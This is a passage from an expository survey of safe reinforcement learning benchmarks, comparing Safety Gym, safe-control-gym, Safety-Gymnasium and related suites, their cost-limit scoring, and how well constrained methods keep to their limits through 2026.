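The Lagrangian methods kept to the limit but got only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with a multiplier got no return and TRPO with a multiplier got about 5 percent of PPO's, although unconstrained learners could make the robot walk. CPO got 55 percent of PPO's return on these tasks but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

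Ray and colleagues concluded that the field needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms. They also argued that model-free learners that do not store past experience can reduce the cost rate only so far, because they must keep having accidents to learn about them.

### A suite from control engineers

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) designed *safe-control-gym* so that control engineers could use it too. Their Toronto group had criticized earlier environments, in the survey by Brunke and colleagues, for hiding what an engineer already knows about a system.

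Their suite has simple machines: a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor that moves in one or two dimensions. The controller has to hold a position or follow a path. The program supplies equations of motion, and it can disturb the commands, the measurements and the machine's physical properties. Constraints take the form

c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 at every step i,

where xᵢ is the state and uᵢ the input. Safety here has its usual meaning in control engineering, a limit that holds at every step even when the model is wrong or something disturbs the machine.

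In one comparison, Yuan and colleagues gave a predictive controller a model whose parameters were overestimated by 150 percent. The controller used a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors. Before any training, it performed as well as the model-free learners did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, and it reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the prior model.

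On the cart and pole, this controller and a barrier-function filter with a learned correction also needed far less data to reduce violations than PPO with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. After training, all three broke the constraints about equally often. In another test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that ran outside its permitted area. The predictive controller compromised between following the path and staying within the limits, while PPO with the safety layer had difficulty doing both.

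Yuan and colleagues also found that a learner trained against adversarial disturbances handled noise in its commands well, but changes in the pole's length less well. Gu and colleagues consider this suite more suitable than Safety Gym for studying how policies transfer to real robots, because it can simulate such imperfections. But all its machines have short equations of motion, which favors methods that use a model.

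### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym depended on a software interface that lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). They added camera images, teams of agents, more robots and speed limits for running robots. In one new task, a robotic hand has to throw a ball to a second hand while keeping a finger joint within half its normal range. They kept the constrained MDP's notion of safety and the limit of 25.

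The table counts the tasks on which four of their methods had an average cost at or below the limit.

| Method | Navigation tasks (of 20) | Speed-limit tasks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 8 | 4 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 14 | 5 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 9 | 6 |

By this count, CPO did at least as well as TRPO with a multiplier, so the 2019 ranking does not hold for every set of tasks and every version of the code. On the task where Car presses buttons, CPO's average cost depended heavily on the code. It was 1.75 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' version, 3.65 times in OpenAI's and 3.30 times in a third.

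Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained methods met the cost limit on the speed tasks. Each method's average over the six tasks did, but TRPO with a multiplier had 2.38 times the permitted cost on the humanoid.

*OmniSafe* (2023), by the same group, is a library of algorithms that works with popular environments. It appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024. A shared library reduces the differences that arise when each team implements competing methods itself. *GUARD* (2023) also builds on Safety Gym and aims to make it easy to add new algorithms and tasks.

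### Recorded data and spacecraft

In 2023, Liu and colleagues published a collection of offline data sets recorded in Safety-Gymnasium and similar simulators. A program learns from the recorded actions, rewards and costs without acting in the environment, and researchers measure the return and average cost of its final policy. Learning this way causes no accidents, though the policies that produced the recordings may have caused many. Thomas also worked with only old records, but wanted a confidence bound before anyone ran the new policy, whereas these scores come from running it in the simulator.

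The aerospace environments that Ravaioli and colleagues released in 2022 include spacecraft docking and formation flight. The learner must stay within hard safety limits, and a runtime assurance system can override it to enforce them. Such a test should also measure how the learner performs without the override, because Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment showed that a learner can come to depend on its backup.

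### Averages and accidents during training

The usual limit applies to the average cost, so a method can meet it even if a few runs have very high costs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured how costs vary between runs in a task where Car drives to a series of goals. They compared a version of their method that limits the average cost with two that penalize only the part of each run's cost above 25.

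| Version | Return | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the average | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Penalizes the excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Penalizes the excess, trained for a single budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first version meets the benchmark's limit, although more than a third of its runs exceed a cost of 25. This is a fault of the scoring more than of the tasks. Safety Gym reports the cost of every step and lets the designer choose the constraint, so researchers can also report the share of runs over a limit.

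A single cost also adds up different kinds of harm. In a harder version of the same task, the cost combines entering hazards, touching vases and knocking them around. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each kind its own budget, the robot earned a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, compared with a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 under a single budget.

According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies measure only the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out accidents during training. Ray and colleagues trained Point for ten million steps, so even a learner that met the cost limit throughout could be unsafe in 250,000 of them. For Doggo, the equivalent is 2.5 million unsafe steps.

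Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because they expected more training to move into the real world, especially for tasks that involve people and are hard to simulate. For that kind of training, the cost rate is at least as important as the final cost. When all the training happens in a simulator, where accidents hurt nobody, arguably only the final policy matters. Belouadah and colleagues also measure how often a learner breaks its limit and how quickly it gets back below it, which makes the course of training clearer.

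### Artificial costs and tuning to the test

The hazards in Safety Gym are circles on the floor that have no physical effect on the robot. Ji and colleagues concede that results from their suite may not transfer to complex real applications, and that they have not fully covered the safety of people who work with AI. Leike and colleagues had defended simple tests as a minimum requirement, since an algorithm that is unsafe in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. However, this argument gives little reason to trust a method that passes.

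Some AI safety researchers object that the designer still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there can be as harmful as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues answer that a program can learn costs from human judgments, as it can learn rewards. *Safe RLHF* later trained a cost model from human judgments of chatbot answers. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks more easily than rewards, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

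Random layouts prevent a learner from memorizing a path, but researchers can still adjust a method until it scores well on familiar robots and obstacles. In their main comparison, Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the best of four cost budgets for each task after training, provided that the average cost stayed below 25. They argue that users would adjust the budget in the same way, and they also tuned the competing methods, several of which improved. In a stricter test, researchers would fix every choice before seeing the tasks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* implied this by asking for a single learner that could avoid catastrophes in every task.

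### How well methods keep to their limits in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng found that constrained methods still often break their limits badly. Feng traced this to updates that pursue as much reward as possible, which leave the policy so close to the limit that a small error in the estimated cost can put it over. Feng's method becomes more cautious when a violation is likely. In the best case, it reduced violations by 99 percent compared with leading methods, and it performed about as well as they did on the tasks.

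In 2026, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's method kept its average cost within the limit of 25 on all 22 of their Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the first Car task above, it had a return of 33.3, while the best earlier methods they know of that met the limit had returns of 29.1 with a learned model and 22.1 without one. The best current methods can therefore meet an average cost limit in simulation and still get a good return. They don't yet keep every run within the limit, since 9.4 percent of the runs behind that return of 33.3 had a cost above 25.

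### Where methods with proofs are tested

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared their method with Lagrangian methods, Saute RL and a method that ends any run that breaks the limit, but not with any shield or verified controller. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses three suites to compare its method with eight competing methods, none of which is a shield or a certified filter.

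Part of the reason is that Safety Gym does not supply the models or error bounds that shields and Lyapunov proofs need, so researchers would first have to model the robot and the moving obstacles.

The scoring also gives them little reason to try, because a filter that prevents every violation gets no more credit for its final cost than a policy with an average cost of 24, and any reward it gives up lowers its rank. The filter would do better on the cost rate, but many studies don't report it.

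Yuan and colleagues' suite is the main exception. It includes barrier-function filters and supports predictive safety filters alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, so researchers can compare these methods on the same machines. But its largest machine has six state variables and two inputs, compared with Doggo's twelve motor controls.
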